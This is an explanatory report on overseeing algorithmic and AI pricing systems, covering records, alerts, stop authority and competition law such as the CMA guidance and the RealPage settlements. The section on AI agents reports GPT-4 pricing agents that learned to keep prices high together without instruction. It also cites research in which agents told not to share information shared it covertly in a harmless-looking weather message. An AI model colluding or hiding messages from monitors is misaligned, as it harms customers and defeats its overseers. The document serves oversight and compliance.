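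Some limits protect the firm's reputation rather than its short-term profit. Spann and colleagues suggest restricting price rises when demand exceeds supply, and note that some firms cap prices in emergencies. A firm can also restrict the algorithm's inputs. Jean-Manuel Izaret of BCG told them that his firm leaves out every variable about who customers are and uses only how they behave.

### Who answers for a price

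Whoever sets these limits also needs to know who may change them. Mark Billige of Simon-Kucher told Spann and colleagues that "someone has to own the pricing decision", whether a person or a system produces the price. He added that whether people accept a system's prices may depend on how senior that owner is.

A firm could make one department responsible for the algorithm's inputs, rules and outputs. That department could trace a wrong price back to the data, but it would also be judging its own work. The firm could instead make IT responsible for the data and marketing responsible for the rules and prices. Each group would do what it knows best, but both could miss an error. If the umbrella shop's weather feed switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, IT would see a working feed and marketing would see unchanged rules, while the algorithm set umbrella prices as if there were a heatwave.

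Pol Vanaerde, founder of the European Pricing Platform, said the hardest part of introducing these systems is getting data scientists, marketing, category managers and pricing staff to work together. Spann and colleagues suggest that a company-wide committee could monitor the system. A committee can compare the departments' goals and question limits that no longer make sense, but one that meets monthly can't deal with a fault that needs fixing within hours.

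These recommendations rest on expert opinion. The closest test of them is the airline simulation, in which correcting only one department's inputs reduced revenue. That result supports giving someone authority over the whole process, but the simulation did not compare a single department with a committee.

A sensible way to combine these roles would be to make one named executive responsible for the prices customers pay. Under that executive, one person would be responsible for the data, another for the objective and rules, and a third for checking the resulting prices and sales. The committee would approve changes to the objective and the limits. A manager with a sales or purchasing target shouldn't be able to loosen a limit alone, because the target is a reason to loosen it. If the allegations about Zillow's overlays are right, requiring a second signature might have led someone to ask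 how long the overlays were meant to last.

### What to record

The person who investigates a wrong price needs to know how the firm arrived at it. The records proposed below are based on the failures above and use the umbrella shop's override in the week the rival closes as an example.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Saved copy of Monday's sales, stock and weather data | Whether the data were wrong or out of date |
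| Model version and objective | Version 12, maximise profit | Whether a software change caused the error |
| Recommended price | 30 | How good the algorithm's own price was |
| Limits applied | None | Whether a limit changed the price |
| Final price | 37.5 | What customers paid |
| Person and time | Store manager, Monday 8.40 | Whom to ask |
| Reason and expected sales | Rival closed, 55 sales expected | Whether the manager's information was right |
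| End date | Sunday | When the override should lapse |

The firm has to save the input data as the algorithm used them, because staff may later correct the database. An analyst can then run the same version of the model on the saved data. If it recommends the same price, the software is working as before, and any fault lies in the data or the model's design. Otherwise, the saved record is incomplete or the software has changed.

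The end date prevents a temporary correction from becoming permanent. It matters most for an adjustment that covers many prices, such as an overlay, because no single price will look strange enough to prompt a review.

### Alerts and the authority to stop

An alert is useful only if someone has time to investigate it. Suppose a retailer with 10,000 prices flags every change above 5 per cent. If that produces 800 alerts each morning and staff can examine 40, they will soon start closing alerts unread. The retailer could instead rank the alerts by the money at risk, which is roughly the price change multiplied by expected sales, and send staff the top 40.

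A limit on single prices can miss errors that are small but widespread, so the firm also needs alerts for groups of prices and for results:

- A data feed stops, or sends the same figures for longer than usual.
- Many prices move in the same direction within an hour.
- A product sells far more or far less than the forecast range.
- Unsold stock or the share of accepted quotes leaves its normal range.
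- One manager's overrides nearly all go in the same direction.

For the most serious alerts, someone on duty should be able to stop the algorithm without asking permission. If an hour's pause would cost an online shop 200 in less accurate prices, and a real fault would lose it 10,000, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above 2 per cent. Few people could be 98 per cent sure that nothing was wrong, and phoning a director for approval would delay the stop while any fault continued. Restarting is less urgent, so the firm can require approval from the executive responsible for prices.

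The firm must also decide what to do after stopping the algorithm. A shop can return to its last approved price list if it has kept a copy outside the pricing system. It should also hold any orders placed at suspect prices, because correcting the prices in the penny sales did not stop goods that were already leaving Amazon's warehouses. A company that buys houses should make no new offers. Staff should practise the procedure, including on a Friday evening.

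### AI agents that set prices

AI agents can change prices repeatedly to pursue a goal without waiting for a person's approval, though McKinsey found in its survey that they were still uncommon in pricing.

Manchon (2026), in the *Fortune* opinion article *Your AI is already setting prices*, describes an unnamed fashion platform whose AI made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Margins rose by 8 per cent in 21 days, but three months later sales were down by 40 per cent. If each euro of sales still brought in 8 per cent more profit, total profit from sales would have fallen by about 35 per cent. Manchon doesn't say what sales would have been without the AI, so the fall may have had other causes.

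Manchon argues that each of an agent's decisions can be defensible while nobody examines their combined effect on customers' trust. An agent may also keep applying something it learned months ago, for example that one group of customers will pay 15 per cent more. Limits on individual prices may not catch either problem, because every price can stay within them.

The platform could have kept a random selection of products or regions under its old pricing system as a comparison group, to see whether sales fell faster where the AI set the prices. Regions would be the better choice if customers who lose trust stop using the whole platform, since sales of every product would then fall. The comparison would have had to run for several months, because the early results looked good.

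A language model may also have no written pricing rule to inspect. The prices it sets depend on plain-language instructions and on patterns it learned in training. Spann and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents built on GPT-4 learned to keep prices high together, although their instructions mentioned only long-run profit. An overseer who read those instructions would have found nothing wrong, so someone also has to check how the agent's prices respond to rivals' prices.

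The table shows how the controls hold up when an agent sets prices, and what supports each of them.

| Control | Use with a fast AI agent | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every price | Impractical: 17,000 prices at one minute each take 283 hours | Hotel managers were too busy to keep up with far fewer prices |
| Floors, ceilings and maximum changes | Still work if a separate program enforces them | Firms use them, but the gift-shop study didn't measure their effect |
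| Random comparison groups | Still work, but may need months | Zalando's randomised trials, which tested people's overrides |
| One executive answers for prices | Still works, and should cover the agent's instructions | Expert opinion, with indirect support from the airline simulation |
| Oversight committee | Can approve goals and limits, but is too slow for single prices | Expert opinion |
| Records | Must also include the agent's instructions and stored memory | Reasoning from past failures |
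| Authority to stop | Needs an automatic trigger, since a person may react too late | Reasoning from past failures |

Staff can still check a random sample of prices. If 2 per cent of the agent's prices are faulty, a daily sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one price in 1,000 is faulty, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, so sampling is better at finding common faults than rare, expensive ones.

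A firm can also keep a fixed set of test cases, such as 50 products with saved data on costs, stock and rivals' prices. The agent prices them every week and whenever someone edits the instructions or the supplier updates the model. Since the cases never change, any shift in the prices must come from a change in the agent or from random variation in its answers. The firm can measure that variation by running the same cases several times on one day. If an edit meant to make the agent "more competitive" cuts the test prices by 20 per cent, the firm will find out before customers see the new prices.

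## Meeting the law's demands on firms that use pricing algorithms

A price can stay within all of a firm's own limits and still break the law. Suppose the umbrella shop's software recommends 37.5 because the rival across the street will close for a week. If the closure was announced on the rival's website, and the software used that announcement, the shop is responding to public news. But if the software's supplier also serves the rival and took the information from the rival's private files, the shop may be using a competitor's confidential plans, which competition law restricts. A manager who checks only the price can't tell which source was used, because the price is the same in both cases.

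### Why a firm answers for its software

Competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices and can also forbid them to exchange information that helps them coordinate. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces these rules whether a person or a program sets the price. The CMA's *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024) says that "not knowing what an algorithm is doing is no excuse" and that both users and suppliers must understand how their tools work. A firm may break the law if it could reasonably have foreseen that a recommendation drew on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told the firm. An overseer therefore has to ask the supplier whether the tool uses such information and keep a record of the answer.

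A firm can also break the law with software that works as intended, and a check for malfunctions would not catch this. Two companies selling posters on Amazon's British site agreed not to undercut each other, then used software to monitor and adjust their prices accordingly. The CMA fined one company, and its managing director was banned for five years from serving as a director of any UK company.

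The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), published on 4 March, sets out four ways algorithms could keep prices high. The checks in the right-hand column are suggestions based on them.

| How it could happen | Example | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree, and software carries out the agreement | The two poster sellers | Who asked for each pricing rule, and why |
| Rivals exchange information through a shared tool | Hotels send unpublished room rates to one supplier | Which data reach the tool, and from whom |
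| Software reacts predictably to rivals | Each shop's software matches any price cut at once, so neither shop gains by cutting | How the software responds when a rival's price falls |
| Advanced AI learns to coordinate | AI agents keep prices high without any instruction to do so | How test prices change with rivals' prices |

The first is plainly illegal, and the second can be. In the third, the main UK prohibition applies only if the firms' conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice, a looser form of coordination. But the CMA can run a market investigation, which lets it deal with the harm without proving that the firms had an understanding.

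The CMA advises firms to train their staff and, where needed, to audit the data and statistical methods behind their prices. For tools built on language models, it suggests testing different wordings of the prompts and explicitly instructing the tools not to collude. Such an instruction is not enough by itself. The CMA cites research in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information, learned to share it covertly in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

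A firm that breaks UK competition law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover, and individuals can face fines, disqualification or, in the most serious cases, prison. The CMA offers up to £250,000 to people who report cartels, and its leniency policy now covers the exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

### The British investigation into hotel data

The CMA opened an investigation on 24 February 2026, and made it public on 2 March, into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared competitively sensitive information through STR, a hotel data tool owned by CoStar. The CMA defines this as information that reduces uncertainty between competitors and could influence their strategy. The case concerns what the hotels may have learned about one another, so having a human manager control room rates wouldn't resolve the concern.

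The CMA planned to gather information until August, according to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026). In June it had not decided whether there was enough evidence to accuse anyone formally. In its summary, *Recent Algorithmic Pricing Developments UK and EU*, the law firm Perkins Coie expected further updates in the second half of the year.

Some of the hotel managers interviewed by Mohammed and Denizci Guillet moved their prices towards the average of their competitors. An overseer should find out what data went into such an average. Unpublished bookings or future prices, even when a supplier combines them into one figure, carry much more legal risk than rates that any guest can see online.

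The case also affects how firms keep records. Anyone who knows or suspects that the CMA is investigating must preserve relevant documents, and the CMA can fine those who fail to do so without a reasonable excuse. A firm that automatically deletes old pricing logs needs a way to suspend the deletion.

### American settlements over apartment rents

The American case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, tests more directly whether a landlord's right to refuse a recommendation protects anyone. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data to set their prices. Landlords could decline a recommendation, but the complaint alleges that RealPage made this difficult and slow and encouraged them to turn on automatic acceptance instead, according to a summary that the American Antitrust Institute, a competition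 think tank, filed as a comment on the settlement (AAI, 2026).

A federal judge approved the department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains several terms about how landlords accept or reject rents:

| Feature | What RealPage must do |
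|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Make each user set the limits, including the largest rise or fall that the software may accept |
| Limit on daily changes | Apply the same percentage limit to rises and falls, and let the user choose it |
| Recommended range | Let users allow recommendations to go as far below the range as they can go above it |
| Rejection and override | Not prohibit, discourage or impede either one |
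| Incentives | Not reward users for accepting rents, or its own staff for persuading them to |

The second term responds to a feature called the governor. The Justice Department alleged that the software adopted the revenue-maximising rent when that rent rose, but used an average that included earlier figures when it fell. If the revenue-maximising rent rose from $2,000 to $2,100 and then dropped back, such a feature would recommend $2,100 after the rise but might recommend $2,050 after the drop. A manager who accepted both recommendations would pass on the whole increase but only half of the decrease, without having decided to treat them differently.

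The terms still allow landlords to delegate pricing within a band, as long as they choose the band themselves. Landlords can also keep an override log of why they rejected recommendations. But a supplier could be impeding overrides if its software required several screens to reject a rent and only one to accept it. The hotel software that Garcia and colleagues studied had a milder version of this design.

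The judgment also restricts the data RealPage can use at two stages. At runtime, when the software calculates a rent, it can't use unaffiliated landlords' confidential data, with a narrow exception for properties with too little history of their own. To train its model of how renters behave, RealPage may use such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. An overseer who checks only the inputs to the current calculation would miss the data used to train the model.

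The federal settlement did not end the litigation. A group of states told the court that the settlement doesn't resolve their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November that a court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in the renters' separate case.

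### What the American cases ask of users

Firms that buy pricing software can face legal action even if they review its recommendations daily. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) alleges that Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 American apartments, and other landlords agreed with RealPage to align their pricing by adopting its software and using it as designed. It also says that Willow Bridge reviewed the software's recommendations every day.

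A manager's review may not remove the effect of competitors' confidential data on prices. Suppose a manager using only the landlord's own data and public information would charge $2,000 for a flat. The software, drawing on competitors' confidential rents, recommends $2,100. The manager thinks this is too high and sets the rent at $2,060. The records show an override, but the confidential data have still raised the rent by $60.

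Willow Bridge agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, bars the company from using outside software that requires it to accept recommended rents or pays it to do so. If it buys from a supplier other than RealPage, it must obtain a certificate that the product meets the judgment's requirements. Every year, a compliance officer must audit the staff who manage rents and at least 12 randomly chosen employees who run properties. All employees must receive annual training.

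The two settlements bind only the companies that signed them, but the Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors applies more widely. Under the November 2024 version, prosecutors judging a company's antitrust compliance programme should ask whether the company assesses the risks of AI and pricing software when it introduces them, and whether its compliance staff understand these tools and take part in the decision to use them.

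Courts don't treat every shared pricing tool as an agreement between its users. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same price-recommendation software. The hotels could reject its prices, and the claim before the court didn't rest on the software sharing their confidential information with one another. Being free to reject recommended prices therefore gives a firm some legal protection, but the ruling is less helpful to a firm whose supplier pools rivals' private data.

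State laws may reach further. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The law forbids using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone else into adopting its recommended price. Because the definition includes recommendations, a tool can meet it even if a manager approves each price. The definition also covers competitor data in general, so a tool that uses only public data may still fall under the law. In 2025, New York adopted a stricter rule for housing, which restricts landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several owners.

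### When the EU's AI Act reaches pricing

The European Union's AI Act has explicit rules on human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, but these include little ordinary pricing. They include AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but not AI that prices car insurance, hotel rooms or clothes. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, and the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027.

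An insurer that uses such a system will have to assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act also mentions the risk of relying too much on the system.

The Act's rule on AI literacy took effect earlier and applied to more firms. From 2 February 2025, it required companies to take steps to ensure that staff who work with AI systems understand them well enough, whether or not the system is high-risk. It could therefore cover a retailer whose software learns demand from data. A simple rule written by a person, such as "match the cheapest rival", generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

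Competition law has no such exemption, since the poster sellers' agreement would have been illegal even with the simplest software. The law firm Paul Weiss reported in March 2026 that European Commission officials had confirmed several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing. A European firm with no duties under the AI Act's oversight rules may therefore still have to explain its prices to a competition authority.

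### Whether a human's final say protects competition

Remedies that keep a person in charge assume that people will decide more independently than software would. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (September 2026), Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the design of pricing software can influence those people. They asked participants to write pricing rules on a screen modelled on the tools that online sellers use.

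The analysis covered 966 people in 483 pairs. Both members of a pair sold the same product, had no costs and could charge any whole number from 2 to 10. In each period, one customer bought from the cheaper seller, or chose a seller at random if the prices were equal. The sellers took turns changing their prices. Each pair played five games of 50 periods, and between games the participants could see the results and revise their rules. They earned more if their rules made more profit.

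Before each game, a participant chose a starting price, a rule for periods after winning the sale and another for periods after losing it, and nobody could intervene once the game began. Each rule could keep the current price, set a fixed price, or move the price relative to the participant's own or the rival's.

These choices could lead to very different prices. If both sellers started at 10, kept their price after a win and matched the rival after a loss, the price would stay at 10. If one seller instead always undercut its rival by 1, the rival would match each cut, and the price would fall to 2 by about the sixteenth period and stay there. A warning against price wars could have a large effect if it changed either the starting price or the response to a loss.

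The researchers randomly assigned pairs to six versions of the screen. Every version allowed the same rules, so participants kept full control. The table gives the average price at which customers bought.

| What participants saw | Average price | Difference from the plain screen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain screen | 3.43 | |
| Chatbot giving neutral advice | 3.52 | +3% (not significant) |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | +20% |
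| Warning, and a chatbot that favoured cooperative rules | 4.15 | +21% |
| Warning, and a menu of three ready-made strategies | 4.26 | +24% |
| Warning, and one button for a strategy that would keep both prices at 10 | 5.28 | +54% |

The button had the largest effect, although many participants ignored it. In the group with the button, 40 per cent of rules generally matched the rival after a loss, compared with 8 per cent on the plain screen. The menu did no better than the warning alone, perhaps because one of its three strategies undercut the rival. The persuasive chatbot also did no better than the warning alone, but participants didn't have to use it, and about a third never sent it a message.

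Higher starting prices and less aggressive rules seem to explain most of the increase. The differences between the screens were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for starting prices, so the screens may have worked partly by changing the starting prices participants chose. But participants chose the starting price and the rules together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Competing firms often use different suppliers, so the researchers also calculated what would happen if only one seller had seen a warning or a button. They took everyone's rules from the first game and ran them against the rules of people who had used the plain screen. The average price would have been 3.23 with two sellers from the plain-screen group, 0.33 higher if one of the two came from the warning group, and 0.63 higher if one came from the button group. These effects were smaller than in the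 main experiment, but a supplier could apparently raise prices somewhat even if it served only one of the competitors.

Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that human oversight doesn't stop a supplier from influencing prices, because the influence works through the people who oversee them. The supplier in their study influenced prices by changing what people saw before they made their own decisions. No confidential data passed between the sellers, and no software overruled them. The researchers suspect that the RealPage settlement's requirement for equal limits on price rises and falls is too narrow, because their screens raised prices without any built-in bias in one direction.

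The experiment found that a supplier can steer human decisions, but not that human oversight makes prices higher than they would otherwise be, because the researchers didn't give the same warnings to software working without people. The results also support only a limited claim about the managers in earlier sections. The participants were not professional sellers, and they wrote rules in advance instead of approving individual prices. They faced one rival and a customer who would buy at any price up to 10, so the two sellers could both raise their prices to 10 without losing sales.

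A further test with language models suggests that people might sometimes hold prices down. The researchers had several models write the rules and told them to maximise their own profit. Pairs using Llama 3.3, an older model, charged less than people with the plain screen, while GLM-5 with reasoning turned on charged more than any of the human groups. When the researchers mixed five versions of the models, the average price was 3.55, not significantly different from the price people set. Mixed pairs in which both sides used reasoning averaged 5.20, but there were only 15 such pairs. The effect of replacing a person with a model would therefore depend on the model.

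Human overrides also lowered prices in Normann and colleagues' pricing game. Participants rejected the software's advice one price at a time, whereas the later experiment influenced people before they wrote their rules. A competition authority can't assume that letting a human make the final decision will have the same effect in both settings.

A firm's own controls may not reveal this kind of influence, because it raises the firm's profit. Average profit per seller in each period was half the market price, so it rose from about 1.72 with the plain screen to 2.64 with the button. Auditors who judge overrides only by profit would count the supplier's advice as a success. They also need to ask why the advice works, and whether it would still work if rivals were competing hard.

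### Questions an overseer should be able to answer

The questions below are based on the guidance, the settlements and the experiment. A firm can go through them before it buys a tool and again each year. They do not replace legal advice, because the rules differ between countries and industries.

| Question | What to have ready | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data feed the tool? | The supplier's written list of data sources, for training and for daily use | The supplier says only that the data are "aggregated" or "anonymous" |
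| What happens if nobody acts? | The default price, the automatic-acceptance limits, and who chose them | Limits that the supplier set, or that treat rises and falls differently |
| How often do managers accept prices unread? | Separate counts of automatic, opened and overridden recommendations | A high acceptance rate with hardly any opened |
| What does the tool encourage? | Saved copies of its warnings, suggested strategies and ready-made rules | Advice that pays off only if competitors follow it too |
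| Who has had competition-law training? | Names, dates and the cases they practised | Training for lawyers but not for those who choose the settings |

Combining or anonymising rivals' confidential data doesn't necessarily make them legally safe to use. The RealPage judgment restricts the sharing of confidential data from other landlords' properties even when the data have been combined or anonymised. A supplier's assurance that no customer can identify a particular rival is therefore not enough to show that the data are safe to use.

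A firm can partly test the supplier's answer. It could ask the supplier to run the same 50 test cases twice, once as usual and once without any competitor's private data. If the recommended prices change, those data are influencing them. If the prices stay the same, the model may still have learned from such data in training, so the firm also needs to know how the supplier trained it.

An adherence figure alone is not enough to answer the third question. Suppose a landlord receives 1,000 recommendations in a month. The software accepts 920 automatically, and managers review the other 80, accepting 60 and overriding 20. Adherence is 98 per cent even though managers overrode a quarter of the prices they reviewed, so the adherence figure could hide the judgment they exercised. The landlord can show that managers really reviewed those 80 prices, but for the other 920 it has to justify the limits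 it set for automatic acceptance. Neither figure would excuse the use of a rival's confidential data.

Managers could also write down a price, or a rule for responding to rivals, before they see the supplier's suggestion. If most of them plan to undercut a competitor but switch to matching its price after reading the supplier's warning about price wars, the overseer will know that the warning is changing their decisions. This wouldn't show that the supplier has broken the law, but a lawyer should see the warning's wording.

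Training should reach everyone who can create legal risk. The law firm Paul Weiss recommends including key people from every team that helps introduce pricing software. That would include the data scientists who choose the inputs, the managers who set the limits and the buyers who deal with suppliers. Sales staff may need training too, because they meet competitors at trade events. Paul Weiss also recommends telling the legal team about a new tool before the company adopts it.

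The cases provide good training exercises. Trainees could decide which of these the firm may use and which to refer to a lawyer: a rent on a public website, a rent that a rival's tenant actually pays, and a competitor's occupancy figures from a telephone survey. In the American settlements, the first counts as public and the other two generally don't. A landlord's software settings also count as sensitive, which may surprise trainees more. A manager who tells a competitor at a user meeting, "We accept anything up to 5 per cent automatically", has revealed something about future prices without naming a price.

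Trainees should also practise what to do when they suspect that a tool uses a rival's private data. They should tell the legal team at once and delete nothing. The firm may have to stop using the tool's recommendations, but its usual fallback, the last approved price list, could be a poor choice if the same tool produced it. The firm needs a price list built from its own records and public information, which will be much easier to prepare before a problem arises.
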